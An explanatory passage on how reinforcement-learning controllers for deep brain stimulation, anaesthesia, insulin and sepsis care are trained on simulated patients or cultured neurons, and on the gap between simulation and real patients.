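# Training medical controllers on simulated patients and using them in real ones

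## Why medical controllers are trained on a model first

A medical controller is a program that repeatedly reads measurements from a patient and sets the treatment, such as insulin for diabetes, an anaesthetic during surgery or electrical pulses to the brain. Traditionally, engineers write the rule that turns measurements into doses, and clinicians adjust it for each person. With reinforcement learning (RL), the program instead learns the rule by trying different doses, receiving a numerical score for each result and favouring the doses that do best over time.

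A controller that learns by trial and error will make mistakes, and a dosing mistake can injure someone. Developers therefore usually train the controller on a patient model, which stands in for the person and can be a set of equations, a model learned from medical records, or living tissue. No one is harmed during this training, but a rule that works on the model may fail in a person, which causes much of the difficulty in this field.

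### Deep brain stimulation as a closed loop

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) treats the tremor, stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease when medication no longer controls these symptoms well enough. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Deep Brain Stimulation for Movement Disorders* (2025), a surgeon passes a thin insulated wire, the lead, through a small opening in the skull into a region that helps control movement, often the subthalamic nucleus. A second wire runs under the skin to a battery-powered pulse generator near the collarbone. The pulses relieve symptoms but do not slow the disease. Surgery carries a low risk of bleeding or infection in the brain, and the stimulation itself can cause tingling, changes in behaviour, and trouble with balance or speech.

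In conventional DBS, a clinician sets the strength, frequency and length of the pulses, and the device repeats them until someone changes the settings. Engineers call this an open loop because the device does not adjust the pulses in response to their effect. Finding good settings is slow. *Stimulation settings in subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation for parkinson's disease* (Schedlich-Teufer, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at a Cologne hospital. Clinicians began about a week after surgery with 130 pulses a second, each lasting 60 microseconds. They carefully raised the strength over several weeks and revised the settings at visits three, six and twelve months after surgery. After a year, only 26% of the 145 patients were still on the basic pattern.

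Symptoms also change within a day as each dose of medication takes effect and wears off, and constant stimulation cannot adjust to these changes. In principle, a closed-loop device can, by measuring an effect of the treatment and using the measurement to set what it delivers next. In DBS, the lead that stimulates can also record the combined electrical activity of the neurons around it. In Parkinson's disease, activity in the beta band, roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second, tends to be strong when medication has worn off and weak when it is working. Beta power can therefore serve as a biomarker, a measurable sign of the disease or of the treatment's effect.

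Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, describe how one commercial device works. It samples the brain signal 250 times a second, computes the power in a narrow band around the patient's own peak, and averages that power every 100 milliseconds. It then adjusts the amplitude, or strength, of its pulses. The faster of its two modes has one threshold. When power stays above it for a few hundred milliseconds, the amplitude climbs to an upper limit within 250 milliseconds, and when power stays below it, the amplitude drops to a lower limit. The slower mode has two thresholds and holds the amplitude steady while power lies between them. Outside that range the amplitude changes gradually, by default taking 2.5 minutes to rise and 5 minutes to fall, which is about as fast as medication acts.

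Adaptive deep brain stimulation is already part of ordinary medicine. Medtronic (2025), the manufacturer, announced in February 2025 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its adaptive system for Parkinson's disease. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports the main trial, which enrolled 68 people who were already stable on constant stimulation. The goal was to lose less than two hours a day of well-controlled time compared with constant stimulation, and 91% of participants met it in the slower mode and 79% in the faster mode. The investigators set the two-hour margin after the fact, and participants knew when they had moved to adaptive treatment, so the trial is better evidence that adaptive stimulation works about as well as constant stimulation than that it works better.

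This device does not learn, so clinicians set its thresholds and limits by hand. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) needed an average of 7.8 programming visits for each of eight patients. At the first follow-up, the amplitude was stuck at its upper or lower limit in 6 of 16 brain hemispheres. They also found a problem specific to closed loops. Some patients have dyskinesia, involuntary movements that too much treatment can provoke, and these movements disturb the recording in a way that looks like high beta power. The device then raises the stimulation, which can make the dyskinesia worse. To contain this in one patient, they had to lengthen the detection time and lower the upper limit. These problems arose even with a simple rule whose two limits were, on average, about 0.6 milliamperes apart. Hand-tuning takes so much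 work that a controller that learns its own rule would be useful, but the feedback problem is a good reason not to let it start learning from scratch in a patient.

### What the learner learns

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) define the standard terms of RL in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* before applying them to other systems. At each step the patient is in some *state*, which the controller knows only through its measurements, such as beta power over the last tenth of a second. The controller takes an *action*, such as setting a new amplitude. The patient's condition changes, and the learner receives a *reward*, a number that stands in for the patient's benefit. In DBS, the reward might be higher when beta power and battery drain are low. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps measurements to actions.

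A good policy has to look further than the next reward, since treatments act with a delay and a dose that helps now may do harm in ten minutes. RL therefore maximises the expected value of the *discounted return*, a sum of all later rewards in which the distant ones count for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

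Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, while with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps later still has about a third of its full weight. The designer's choice of $\gamma$ is partly a medical judgment, because it sets how much a later side effect counts against relief now.

The learner estimates the return that each action brings in each state. It tries an action, observes the reward and the next state, and revises its estimate. It usually chooses the action that looks best so far, but occasionally tries another because it cannot learn the value of an action it never tries. In RL, this is called exploration.

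The usual mathematics also assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is only approximately true for patients, because two people with identical readings may have different amounts of a drug still on its way to the brain.

This procedure can use a patient model instead of a real patient, because the learner only needs something that accepts an action and returns a new measurement and a reward.

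### Why an untrained learner cannot begin on a patient

At the start of training, a controller's estimates are empty and its actions are close to random. In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014) built a controller for propofol, an intravenous anaesthetic, and expected its early dosing decisions to be arbitrarily poor. High doses of propofol depress breathing and circulation, and after an overdose the controller could only stop the pump and wait for the body to clear the excess. So the researchers trained it on a simulated patient before testing it on volunteers.

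Training also required far more practice than any person could provide. It took 50 million simulated episodes, each with 1,000 dosing choices at five-second intervals. In real time, that would be about 7,900 years of continuous anaesthesia, but a desktop computer ran the episodes in about a week.

Some controllers need much less training. In *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation*, Carter, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a DBS controller on a simulated brain for at most 5,000 steps of 100 milliseconds, or a little over eight minutes of stimulation, which a patient could sit through. The simplicity of the simulated brain may explain why so few steps were enough as much as the learning method does. But individual trials can be dangerous even when few are needed, which is another reason to train on a model first. During training, this controller could choose any frequency from 0 to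 185 pulses a second and any amplitude up to twice the value that Carter and colleagues take as typical of clinical DBS. They note that high frequencies can cause a weak voice, disturbed eye movements and nausea.

A simulation can also be restarted from any condition the developer chooses. Moore and colleagues began each episode with a random amount of propofol already in the simulated body, so that the controller practised recovering from states no anaesthetist would knowingly put a patient in. Carter and colleagues ended each episode after one second and began another. A real brain can't be reset, so the effects of an early mistake carry over into the next trial, where they make the results harder to learn from as well as harming the patient.

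The case for training on a model is strong, but such training introduces model mismatch, which is any difference between the patient model and the patient that affects control. Liu and colleagues define the resulting sim-to-real gap as a policy's score in simulation minus its score on the same measure in the real system. Brain stimulation gives particular reason to expect a gap because, according to the review *Brain Modeling for Control* (Acharya, Ruf and Nozari, 2022), researchers still poorly understand exactly how stimulation interacts with the brain's network of connections. People who simulate DBS therefore have to guess at part of the mechanism, whereas those who simulate a robot arm can use well-tested mechanics.

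### Two things with the name "brain-on-chip"

The term "brain-on-chip" regularly causes confusion. It usually means living neurons grown on a chip with electrodes that can both stimulate the cells and record from them, but Carter and colleagues use it for a purely computational model. Their model consists of equations for four brain regions, the thalamus, the subthalamic nucleus and two parts of the globus pallidus, with ten neurons in each. For each neuron, the equations track the voltage across the cell membrane as sodium, potassium and calcium currents flow through it.

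The title of their paper can mislead in the same way. "In vivo" means in a living body, but Carter and colleagues did all of the training and testing in software. They restricted the controller to signals that they say an implanted lead could supply, in the hope that training might one day continue in patients.

A claim that a controller "worked on a brain-on-chip" is hard to evaluate without knowing whether the test used a computational model or living cells. A model's output follows entirely from its equations, including any mistakes its builders made. Living cells can react in ways that nobody wrote into a model, which makes them a harder test in one respect, but a cell culture can't show tremor or loss of speech.

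### From the model to the patient, and after

Developers follow roughly the same steps whatever stands in for the patient. They choose a patient model, then decide what the controller will measure and what the reward will be. These decisions must already take the real patient into account, because a signal that exists only in the simulation is useless at the bedside. They train the policy and try to prepare it for patients who differ from the model and from one another. Then they gather enough evidence to justify a first, closely supervised use in people. The question of whether the controller should keep learning in the patient comes up only after that.

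A controller trained on a model may still need changes once it is tested in people. When Moore and colleagues ran pilot studies in volunteers, noise, filtering and delay in the measurements made the control oscillate, and they had to change how the controller processed its readings.

The simplest course is to freeze the policy at deployment so that it stops learning. A frozen policy, which regulators call "locked", still varies the treatment from moment to moment, but it always responds to the same measurements in the same way (or, if the policy includes an element of chance, with the same odds). A continuing learner keeps revising its policy, so a given set of inputs may produce a different output before and after a change, as the FDA puts it in its glossary of digital health terms. As a middle course, developers can retrain the policy between clinic visits and freeze it again before the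 patient goes home.

The word "adaptive" can mislead here because it has two meanings. Adaptive DBS adjusts the stimulation by a rule that stays fixed until a clinician edits it, while the FDA's glossary defines an "adaptive model" as one that continues to learn. Thousands of people could therefore have an adaptive device in the first sense without any policy changing by itself. The AI-based medical software that the FDA had cleared or approved by 2019 had also typically been locked before it went on sale, according to an FDA discussion paper from that year.

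Carter and colleagues hope for a controller that is trained in simulation and then makes small adjustments to suit its patient, with no further tuning by a neurologist. Such a controller has to meet more requirements than one whose policy is frozen after training. A frozen policy needs a reward only during training, when the simulation can compute it from quantities that no electrode could measure, whereas a controller that keeps learning needs a reward that the device can measure in the patient for as long as learning lasts. It also has to keep trying actions on the patient whose effects it does not yet know, and each revision makes it slightly different from the controller that passed the tests.

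## Choosing a computational model of the patient

The model a controller trains on must respond to treatment roughly as a patient would, and it must run fast enough for the controller to repeat its trials thousands or millions of times. A common choice is a set of differential equations, which specify how fast each quantity changes based on the quantities' current values. A computer uses these rates to update the simulated patient in small time steps. The best-known models for DBS, propofol and insulin differ greatly in what they include, and a designer can use each to answer only some questions.

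### The brain circuit in Parkinson's disease

Many of the simulated brains used for DBS, including the one in Carter and colleagues' experiments, are versions of a network Rubin and Terman published in 2004. According to the review *Computational Modeling and Neuroimaging Techniques for Targeting during Deep Brain Stimulation*, they built it by writing equations for the membrane of each type of neuron, then used the equations to predict how the cells would fire under different conditions. Other researchers, including So and colleagues in 2012, have since revised the network.

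The network is based on a hypothesis about why people with Parkinson's disease struggle to move. The thalamus relays movement signals from the cortex, and the inner part of the globus pallidus inhibits it. Under the hypothesis, as *Towards model-based control of Parkinson's disease* describes it, cells in the inner globus pallidus normally fire irregularly and do not disturb the relay. In Parkinson's disease they fire in partly synchronised bursts, 3 to 8 times a second, and the thalamus no longer passes the signals on faithfully. In simulations, DBS makes the inhibition steady, which, according to *Understanding entangled cerebral networks*, prevents bursts in the thalamus and restores the relay.

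Gupta, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation*, give the equation for a neuron in the subthalamic nucleus, where the electrode delivers its pulses:

$$C_m \frac{dv}{dt} = I_{app} + I_{DBS}(t) - I_{GPe} - \sum_{k=1}^{6} I_k$$

Here $v$ is the voltage across the cell's membrane and $C_m$ is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The sum covers six currents that flow through the membrane itself: a general leak, sodium, potassium, two kinds of calcium current, and a potassium current that quietens the cell after it fires. $I_{GPe}$ comes from neurons in the outer globus pallidus, and $I_{app}$ is a background current from outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues simulate Parkinson's disease by reducing $I_{app}$ to represent the loss of dopamine, and simulate DBS by adding the current $I_{DBS}$. The thalamic neurons have a similar equation, with inhibition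 from the inner globus pallidus and random pulses from the cortex that average 14 a second.

These pulses make it possible to score the relay. Gao, Naumann and colleagues, in *Model-Based Design of Closed Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controller using Reinforcement Learning*, count a response as correct if a thalamic neuron fires exactly once within 25 milliseconds of a cortical pulse. The error index is the share of responses that are wrong:

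$$\mathrm{EI} = \frac{\text{wrong responses}}{\text{thalamic neurons} \times \text{cortical pulses}}$$

They put errors at about one in a thousand in a healthy brain and one in every few in a brain with Parkinson's disease. Their learner received both the error index and beta power, and the resulting controller used 70% less energy than ordinary fixed-frequency stimulation while keeping the model's signs of disease low. But current implants cannot measure the error index, as Gupta and colleagues point out, so this result does not show that an implant could do the same with the signals it has. (Gao and colleagues' "Brain on Chip" is, like Carter and colleagues', purely computational.)

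The equations describe types of cell rather than any particular patient. Gao and colleagues report that earlier work validated their version of the model in live rats, and that ten neurons per region behave almost exactly like networks many times larger. These findings give some support to the model's circuit rhythms, but the model does not simulate limbs, speech or mood. Its cortical pulses also arrive at random, regardless of activity in the rest of the circuit, whereas a real patient's cortical signals change when the patient begins to move.

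Beta power means something slightly different in the model than in a patient. Both groups compute it separately for each neuron in the inner globus pallidus and then average the results. A real electrode picks up the summed activity of many neurons, which is strong mainly when they fire together. Ten neurons oscillating out of step would have high beta power in the model, but their signals would largely cancel out at an electrode. It is also unclear how much beta activity itself matters. *Beta Frequency Oscillations in the Subthalamic Nucleus Are Not Sufficient* reports that these rhythms alone did not cause parkinsonian slowness in rats, so a policy could suppress them in a simulation without its stimulation helping patients move.

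Magnusson and Leventhal (2021), in *Revisiting the "Paradox of Stereotaxic Surgery"*, raise a more basic objection to models in which the globus pallidus acts as a gate on the thalamus. Surgically destroying part of the inner globus pallidus can help both people who move too little and people who move too much. If the region simply held movement back, the operation should make the second group worse. The objection applies less to a model based on bursts, because destroying the cells also ends the bursts. But that model is still only one account of how DBS works, and a policy trained on it may depend on that account being right.

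The model is therefore best suited to studying the pulses themselves. Gupta and colleagues used it to search for a frequency and amplitude that lower beta power without wasting energy, and the search typically settled in under two minutes of simulated treatment. The model cannot be used to predict whether a patient would walk better or begin to slur words with those settings.

### Propofol in the body

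The propofol model that Moore and colleagues used is much simpler, because it follows amounts of a drug instead of individual cells. Propofol enters a central compartment, which roughly corresponds to the blood, and moves between it and two others that represent tissues with fast and slow uptake. Writing $A$ for the amount in each compartment and $u$ for the infusion rate, the central compartment follows

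$$\frac{dA_c}{dt} = u - (k_{c0} + k_{cr} + k_{cs})A_c + k_{rc}A_r + k_{sc}A_s$$

The subscripts give the direction of flow, so $k_{cr}$ is the transfer rate from the central to the rapid compartment, and $k_{c0}$ is the rate at which the body breaks the drug down. Propofol takes time to affect the brain, so the model adds an "effect site" of negligible volume. Its concentration $C_e$ moves towards the central concentration $C_c$ at a rate $k_{e0}$, and a fitted curve $f$ turns it into a reading:

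$$\frac{dC_e}{dt} = k_{e0}\,(C_c - C_e), \qquad \mathrm{BIS} = f(C_e)$$

The bispectral index (BIS) is a score that a monitor computes from electrical activity recorded at the scalp. It runs from 100, when a person is fully awake, to 0, when the brain shows no electrical activity.

Moore and colleagues set $k_{e0}$ to 0.17 per minute, so the effect-site concentration takes about four minutes to close half the gap to a steady concentration in the blood. A controller that kept infusing until the BIS reached its target would overshoot, since much of the drug it had given would not yet have acted. Because the model includes this delay, a controller trained on it can learn to reduce the infusion early.

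The transfer rates come from an existing model based on measurements in people, and they depend on height, weight, age and sex. Moore and colleagues modelled the curve with a small neural network trained on the median response of 18 young, healthy volunteers. A median curve describes a typical person, so it doesn't show that two people with the same concentration can be at different depths of anaesthesia. The training patient was also typical, a 21-year-old man who was 170 centimetres tall and weighed 75 kilograms. Only $k_{e0}$ varied during training, by up to 25% either way. The researchers added surgical stimulation, measurement noise and differences in sensitivity to propofol when they tested the finished policy.

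The equations don't include breathing or blood pressure. They can be used to test how quickly and steadily a controller reaches a BIS target, but not whether a dose would bring a frail patient's blood pressure dangerously low. Treating $k_{e0}$ as constant is also a simplification, since the real delay varies, partly with how fast the drug is given.

### Glucose and insulin in type 1 diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so a pump or injections must supply it. The standard model for testing insulin controllers is the UVA/Padova simulator, named after the universities of Virginia and Padua, which the FDA accepts in place of some animal testing. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DTR-Bench*, set out the equations of an open-source version. Glucose moves between the blood plasma ($G_p$) and the tissues ($G_t$):

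$$\frac{dG_p}{dt} = EGP + Ra - U_{ii} - E - k_1 G_p + k_2 G_t$$

$$\frac{dG_t}{dt} = -U_{id} + k_1 G_p - k_2 G_t$$

Plasma gains glucose from the liver ($EGP$) and from digested food ($Ra$). It loses glucose to organs that take it up without insulin ($U_{ii}$) and, when levels are high, to the urine ($E$). Insulin increases uptake by tissues ($U_{id}$) and, after a further delay, reduces what the liver releases. Three more equations describe how each meal turns from solid to liquid in the stomach and then passes into the gut. An insulin controller therefore has to match two delays, one for the meal and one for the dose.

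The simulator's main advantage over the propofol model is that it represents many different patients. The full version has 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, each with different parameter values, and the open-source version has ten of each. A developer can find out that a policy works for most adults but drives some children's blood glucose dangerously low, which testing on a single typical patient would not show. Luo and colleagues say the equations are based on data from 300 real patients. The full version also has 300 virtual patients, so that figure may be a count of simulated people instead of real ones.

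A 2013 revision of the simulator added glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose, and changed the body's response to low glucose. A later version let insulin sensitivity vary over the day. The equations in *DTR-Bench* have no term for glucagon, so simulated patients may recover from low glucose differently in two papers that both report results "on the UVA/Padova simulator".

The *DTR-Bench* equations do not include exercise or illness. They suit questions about a day of ordinary meals, such as how a controller should split insulin between a steady background flow and extra doses for food. They are less suited to emergencies. An episode ends early only if glucose falls below 10 milligrams per decilitre or rises above 600, so the simulation can continue at levels that would put a real patient in hospital.

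### How much detail is worth its cost

Each mechanism added to a patient model increases computing time. The propofol model needs so little calculation that Moore and colleagues could simulate more than 80,000 dosing steps a second during a week of training. The Parkinson's network needs far more calculation for each simulated second because it simulates rapid voltage changes in 40 neurons.

Leaving out individual neurons is one way to save time. *Quantitative theory of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (Müller and Robinson, 2018) models the average activity of whole populations of cells. Its equations still produce the slow 4 to 8 hertz rhythm and the beta rhythm of Parkinson's disease, and simulated DBS suppresses the beta rhythm. If a controller reads only beta power, a model of this kind may contain everything the controller can use.

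Kuzmina, Kriukov and colleagues (2025), in *Neurophysiologically Realistic Environment for Comparing Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Algorithms*, keep separate neurons but reduce each to a single number, its phase $\theta$, which is its position in a repeating cycle. They considered the early models of Parkinson's disease too simple and the recent detailed ones too slow. Their neurons follow the Kuramoto model, a standard description of how oscillators fall into step:

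$$\frac{d\theta_n}{dt} = \omega_n + A\,V(\theta_n) + \frac{K}{N}\sum_{m} W_{mn}\sin(\theta_m - \theta_n)$$

Without input from other neurons or the electrode, neuron $n$ cycles at its natural frequency $\omega_n$. The sum is the influence of all the other neurons, with overall strength $K$ and a weight $W_{mn}$ that depends on the distance between neurons $m$ and $n$. The middle term is the effect of an electrode voltage $A$ on the neuron. This effect depends on the neuron's distance from the electrode and where it is in its cycle. When enough neurons synchronize, the simulated electrode records bursts of strong beta activity lasting 0.4 to 1.5 seconds, even though no equation was written specifically to produce them.

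This model is fast enough to train each of several algorithms for 2.4 million steps on 512 neurons. But it has no ion channels or thalamus, so it cannot be used to calculate an error index or test the hypothesis about bursts and the relay. Neither this model nor the Rubin-Terman equation includes medication that wears off over several hours. A designer can use either one to work out when to send the next pulse, but would have to add medication to imitate the slow mode of the commercial adaptive device, which adjusts over minutes as medication takes effect.

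### Test environments with noise, drift and varied patients

Kuzmina and colleagues used the computing time they had saved to simulate problems that occur in practice. They could not get algorithms to learn well with every complication present, so they built three levels of difficulty. At the first level, the electrode sits exactly where the beta rhythm arises. At the second, it sits away from that spot and records and stimulates only part of the relevant tissue. At the third, the electrode also shifts over time, scar tissue weakens its contact with the brain, and the neurons' natural frequencies drift.

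They compared a standard engineering controller, PID, with several learning algorithms. PID responds to the size of an error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns by trial and error with a bonus for varying its choices, while deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) learns one definite action for each state. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is a form of offline RL, which learns from recorded data with no new trials. The first number in the table is the beta power that remained, as a percentage of its untreated level, and the second is the energy used, as a percentage of that used by constant high-frequency stimulation. Lower is better for both.

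| Controller | Basic | Electrode off target | Changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant stimulation | 20 / 100 | 34 / 100 | 30 / 100 |
| PID | 19 / 100 | 33 / 100 | 43 / 100 |
| SAC | 27 / 88 | 36 / 87 | 37 / 89 |
| DDPG | 27 / 100 | 37 / 81 | 94 / 90 |
| IQL | 30 / 99 | 39 / 100 | 27 / 100 |

An algorithm chosen for its results on the simpler levels would be a poor choice for the third, where the electrode and the brain begin to change. At the second level, DDPG looks like the best compromise because it suppresses beta power about as well as SAC and uses less energy, but at the third it is almost useless. IQL goes from the weakest suppression of the three algorithms at the second level to the strongest at the third, although it saves almost no energy.

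The finding that the order changes is more reliable than the exact order, because Kuzmina and colleagues did not tune the algorithms and, as they note, PID needed a separate error signal instead of the learners' reward. No learner clearly beat constant stimulation on both measures. SAC's policy, which consisted almost entirely of negative pulses of about 4.7 volts, also shows how a learner can benefit from an omission in its model. In patients, a balancing pulse of opposite charge helps to avoid tissue damage, but the model does not include tissue damage, so nothing in training discouraged one-sided pulses.

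Luo and colleagues tested twelve algorithms on four medical problems: chemotherapy, chemotherapy combined with radiotherapy, sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) and type 1 diabetes. They started with the original simulators, then varied the patients, then added noise to the measurements, and finally removed some measurements. In the original diabetes simulator, the SAC algorithm had the highest average reward, about 171. With varied patients, its average fell to −152, and none of the twelve algorithms averaged above zero.

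Rankings also changed in the chemotherapy simulator. A version of SAC that chooses among fixed dose levels came tenth of twelve in the original simulator and narrowly first with all the complications added. The same algorithm with a memory of earlier measurements fell from second to seventh. Memory gave no consistent advantage across the four problems, even though it should help when part of the patient's state is hidden. Small differences in rank mean little here, since results for individual episodes varied by more than 350 points around averages of roughly 130 or less.

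Luo and colleagues' results are mixed, although they describe a consistent decline in performance as conditions become more realistic. In the combined chemotherapy and radiotherapy simulator, eight of the twelve algorithms scored higher once patients varied, some only slightly. The varied patients may have been easier to treat on average, or the variety may have kept the algorithms from settling on a poor policy. A developer therefore cannot assume that a simulator that looks harder will always give a more cautious estimate of performance.

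Both of these environments use equations or rules that people wrote. Wang, Kawano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, instead learned much of their simulator from hospital records of patients with sepsis. They wrote simple equations linking oxygen levels, consciousness, urine output, liver function and lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues get too little oxygen, then trained a neural network to correct the equations to fit the records. The controller sets oxygen, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The simulator can advance by any length of time, so the controller can also choose how long to wait before it measures and treats again.

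One study built 110 simulators, each fitted to one patient, and compared policies trained on a patient's own simulator with policies trained on a model of the whole population. With flexible timing, SAC had an average organ failure score (lower is better) of 4.95 when trained individually and 6.85 when trained on the population. Flexible timing improved the individual SAC policies by about 14% but made the population ones slightly worse. However, the comparison is biased towards individual training, because each individual policy was tested on the simulator it was trained on, while the population policy had not been trained on that simulator. A fair test would need to evaluate the policies on a second, independent model of each patient, or on the patient.

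The ranking of the algorithms also depended on the measure, and using the organ-failure score alone would have favored a less safe policy. The policy with the best organ-failure score kept lactate below the safety limit 86% of the time. Another algorithm, which had an explicit penalty for crossing that limit, kept lactate below it 97% of the time but had a worse organ-failure score of 6.19.

Wang and colleagues also do not simulate blood pressure, which clinicians give vasopressors to raise. In the hand-written equations these drugs only do harm, by raising lactate and reducing urine output, so any benefit has to come from the learned correction. Hospital records are a weak source for that correction because the sickest patients tend to receive the most vasopressors, and a network can easily attribute the effects of severe illness to the drug. The organ-failure score also counts vasopressor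 use itself as a sign of failure, so a policy could improve its score by withholding a drug that a real patient needs.

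## Training on living neurons in a dish

Living neurons can react in ways that nobody wrote into a model. Engineers had proposed delayed feedback control, which uses a system's own recent activity to steer it, for breaking up the synchronised rhythms of diseases such as Parkinson's, but researchers had tried it only in simulation. *Disrupting abnormal neuronal oscillations with adaptive delayed feedback control* reports the first test on living neurons, in which the conventional version made the oscillations worse.

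Tissue in a dish is also easier to access than a brain. Kumar (2014), at the University of Freiburg, used cultured neurons because nobody could yet test the full range of stimulation settings in a living animal.

### How a program exchanges signals with tissue

The simplest preparation is a culture of separated cells. For *Autonomous Optimization of Targeted Stimulation of Neuronal Networks* (Kumar, Wülfing and colleagues, 2016), the Freiburg group took cortex from newborn rats, broke it up with enzymes and let the cells grow into a new network on a grid of 59 small electrodes half a millimetre apart. Each electrode picks up the voltage spikes of nearby cells. Software counts a spike whenever the signal reaches six to eight times the background noise. A second program uses the spike times to decide when to send a pulse back through one of the electrodes, and its reward comes from the network's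 response to that pulse.

A culture keeps none of the brain's original wiring. A slice of brain about half a millimetre thick keeps some of it but survives for only a few hours in warm, oxygenated fluid. Researchers can also grow cells into small three-dimensional balls, either simple clusters called spheroids or organoids, which develop some of the structure of brain tissue. All of these need fast, reliable links between electrodes and software. *CL API* (Hogan et al., 2026) offers a common programming interface so that laboratories do not each have to build their own.

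### Suppressing seizures in brain slices

*Adaptive Control of Epileptic Seizures using Reinforcement Learning* (Guez, McGill University, 2010) used slices of rat hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. The drug 4-aminopyridine made the slices produce seizure-like discharges. Earlier work had shown that delivering one pulse a second to part of the hippocampus suppresses nearly all of these discharges, so the learned policy's best chance of improving on that method was to use fewer pulses.

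The policy came from offline RL. Researchers had recorded slices from four animals while pacing them at 0.5, 1 or 2 pulses a second, with rests in between, and had marked by hand which stretches contained seizures. Every 1.6 seconds the program condensed the last 13 seconds of recording into 109 numbers, mostly the strength of the signal at different frequencies. It then chose one of the three pacing rates or no stimulation. The reward was

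$$r_t = -\,[\text{seizure at } t] \;-\; 0.04\,[\text{stimulation at } t]$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. One step of seizure therefore cost as much as 25 steps of stimulation.

Guez used fitted Q iteration, in which $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The program begins by predicting only the immediate reward. It then refits its predictions to the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next recorded state. It repeats this many times, and each round accounts for one more future step. The program makes its predictions with a large set of randomised decision trees, which let it estimate values for brain signals that do not appear exactly in the recordings.

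Guez's colleagues then ran the policy on live slices. Each slice received steady pacing at one pulse a second, then the learned policy, then steady pacing at the average rate the policy had just used in that slice. The last condition is a good control because it matches the policy's average rate but not its timing. In 11 runs, the policy suppressed seizures about as well as steady pacing at one pulse a second and better than steady pacing at the matched rate. It averaged fewer than one pulse a second in seven runs but more in the other four.

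A later paper, *Adaptive Control of Epileptiform Excitability in an In Vitro Model* (Panuccio, Guez and colleagues, 2013), followed the same sequence with a policy trained on about 12 hours of recordings, some of them from slices under an early version of the controller. The table gives the average share of time the test slices spent in seizure.

| Treatment | Before | During | Slices |
|---|---|---|---|
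| One pulse a second | 24% | 2% | 11 |
| Learned policy | 16% | 1% | 11 |
| Steady pacing at the policy's average rate | 16% | 5% | 9 |

All three treatments clearly reduced seizures, but the differences between them were not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so the evidence that the policy's timing matters is weak. Guez found an advantage when comparing the policy directly with matched pacing, whereas Panuccio and colleagues compared all three treatments at once in nine slices, which makes a difference between any two harder to detect. The two reports may also share some experiments, since both describe 11 runs of the same sequence. The claim that the policy uses fewer pulses has better support, since its average rate was below one pulse a second in most slices.

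The treatments always came in the same order, which complicates the comparison further. According to Guez, slices spend less time in seizure as an experiment goes on, so pacing at one pulse a second was always tested when the tissue was most active.

The slice experiments show that a fixed policy can work on tissue that supplied none of its training data. A controller must also work in new patients, but this was a more limited test because every slice came from the same breed of rat and had seizures caused by the same drug.

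### Forecasting seizures in spheroids

Panuccio later worked with a group at Aarhus University on a controller that sends one pulse at a time. In *Closed-loop control of seizure activity via real-time seizure forecasting*, Sadeghi, Fernández Khatiboun and colleagues (2025) built it using neuromorphic computing, which processes information as brief spikes, much as neurons do, and could run on very little power. They tested it on spheroids of about 30,000 cells from the hippocampus of rat embryos. These spheroids produce seizure-like activity without a drug.

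The controller passes the recorded signal through a fixed, randomly connected network of artificial neurons, and two output neurons learn to interpret that network's activity. Spheroids that have seizures and spheroids that don't both produce short discharges, and the output neurons learned from labelled recordings to distinguish between discharges from the two kinds of spheroid. During treatment, the controller triggered a single pulse each time it forecast a seizure.

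The controller was trained with reward-modulated spike-timing-dependent plasticity, using labels on recordings as the reward. Because it did not learn by trying pulses and observing their effects, it is a trained forecaster connected to a stimulator rather than a treatment policy like McGill's.

In 15 experiments, the spheroids spent an average of 23.2% of the time in seizure before stimulation, 0.6% during a 20-minute session and 25.8% afterwards. The seizures' return shows that the tissue had not simply died or gone quiet. But Sadeghi and colleagues did not compare their controller with any other pattern of pulses. Steady pacing had nearly abolished seizures in the McGill slices, so perhaps pulses at random times would have done nearly as well here. A matched-rate comparison like Guez's would help test this. A knowledgeable person also had to tune the controller by hand before each session,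 which Sadeghi and colleagues describe as rather time-consuming.

### Finding the right moment in a cultured network

The Freiburg experiments tested whether a learner could control living neurons at all, and did not treat any disease. The researchers used a task simple enough that they could calculate the right answer.

Cultured networks fire in spontaneous bursts separated by quiet periods. A pulse soon after a burst evokes few spikes because the neurons are still recovering. Waiting longer gives a stronger response but risks another spontaneous burst, in which case the learner loses its chance to stimulate. Kumar and colleagues modelled the expected number of evoked spikes for a pulse $t$ seconds after a burst as

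$$f(t) = \left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]\left[A\,(1 - e^{-\lambda t}) + B\right]$$

The first bracket is the probability that no new burst has occurred by time $t$. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ describe how long the network's quiet periods last. The second bracket is the strength of the response, which grows at rate $\lambda$ as the network recovers and then levels off. The product has a single peak, at about 2.5 seconds in one network and 1.5 seconds in another.

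The learner did not have this formula. It knew only how long ago the last burst had ended, in steps of half a second, and at each step it could wait or stimulate. Its reward was the number of spikes it evoked, or zero if a burst came first. After each step it updated its estimate by Q-learning:

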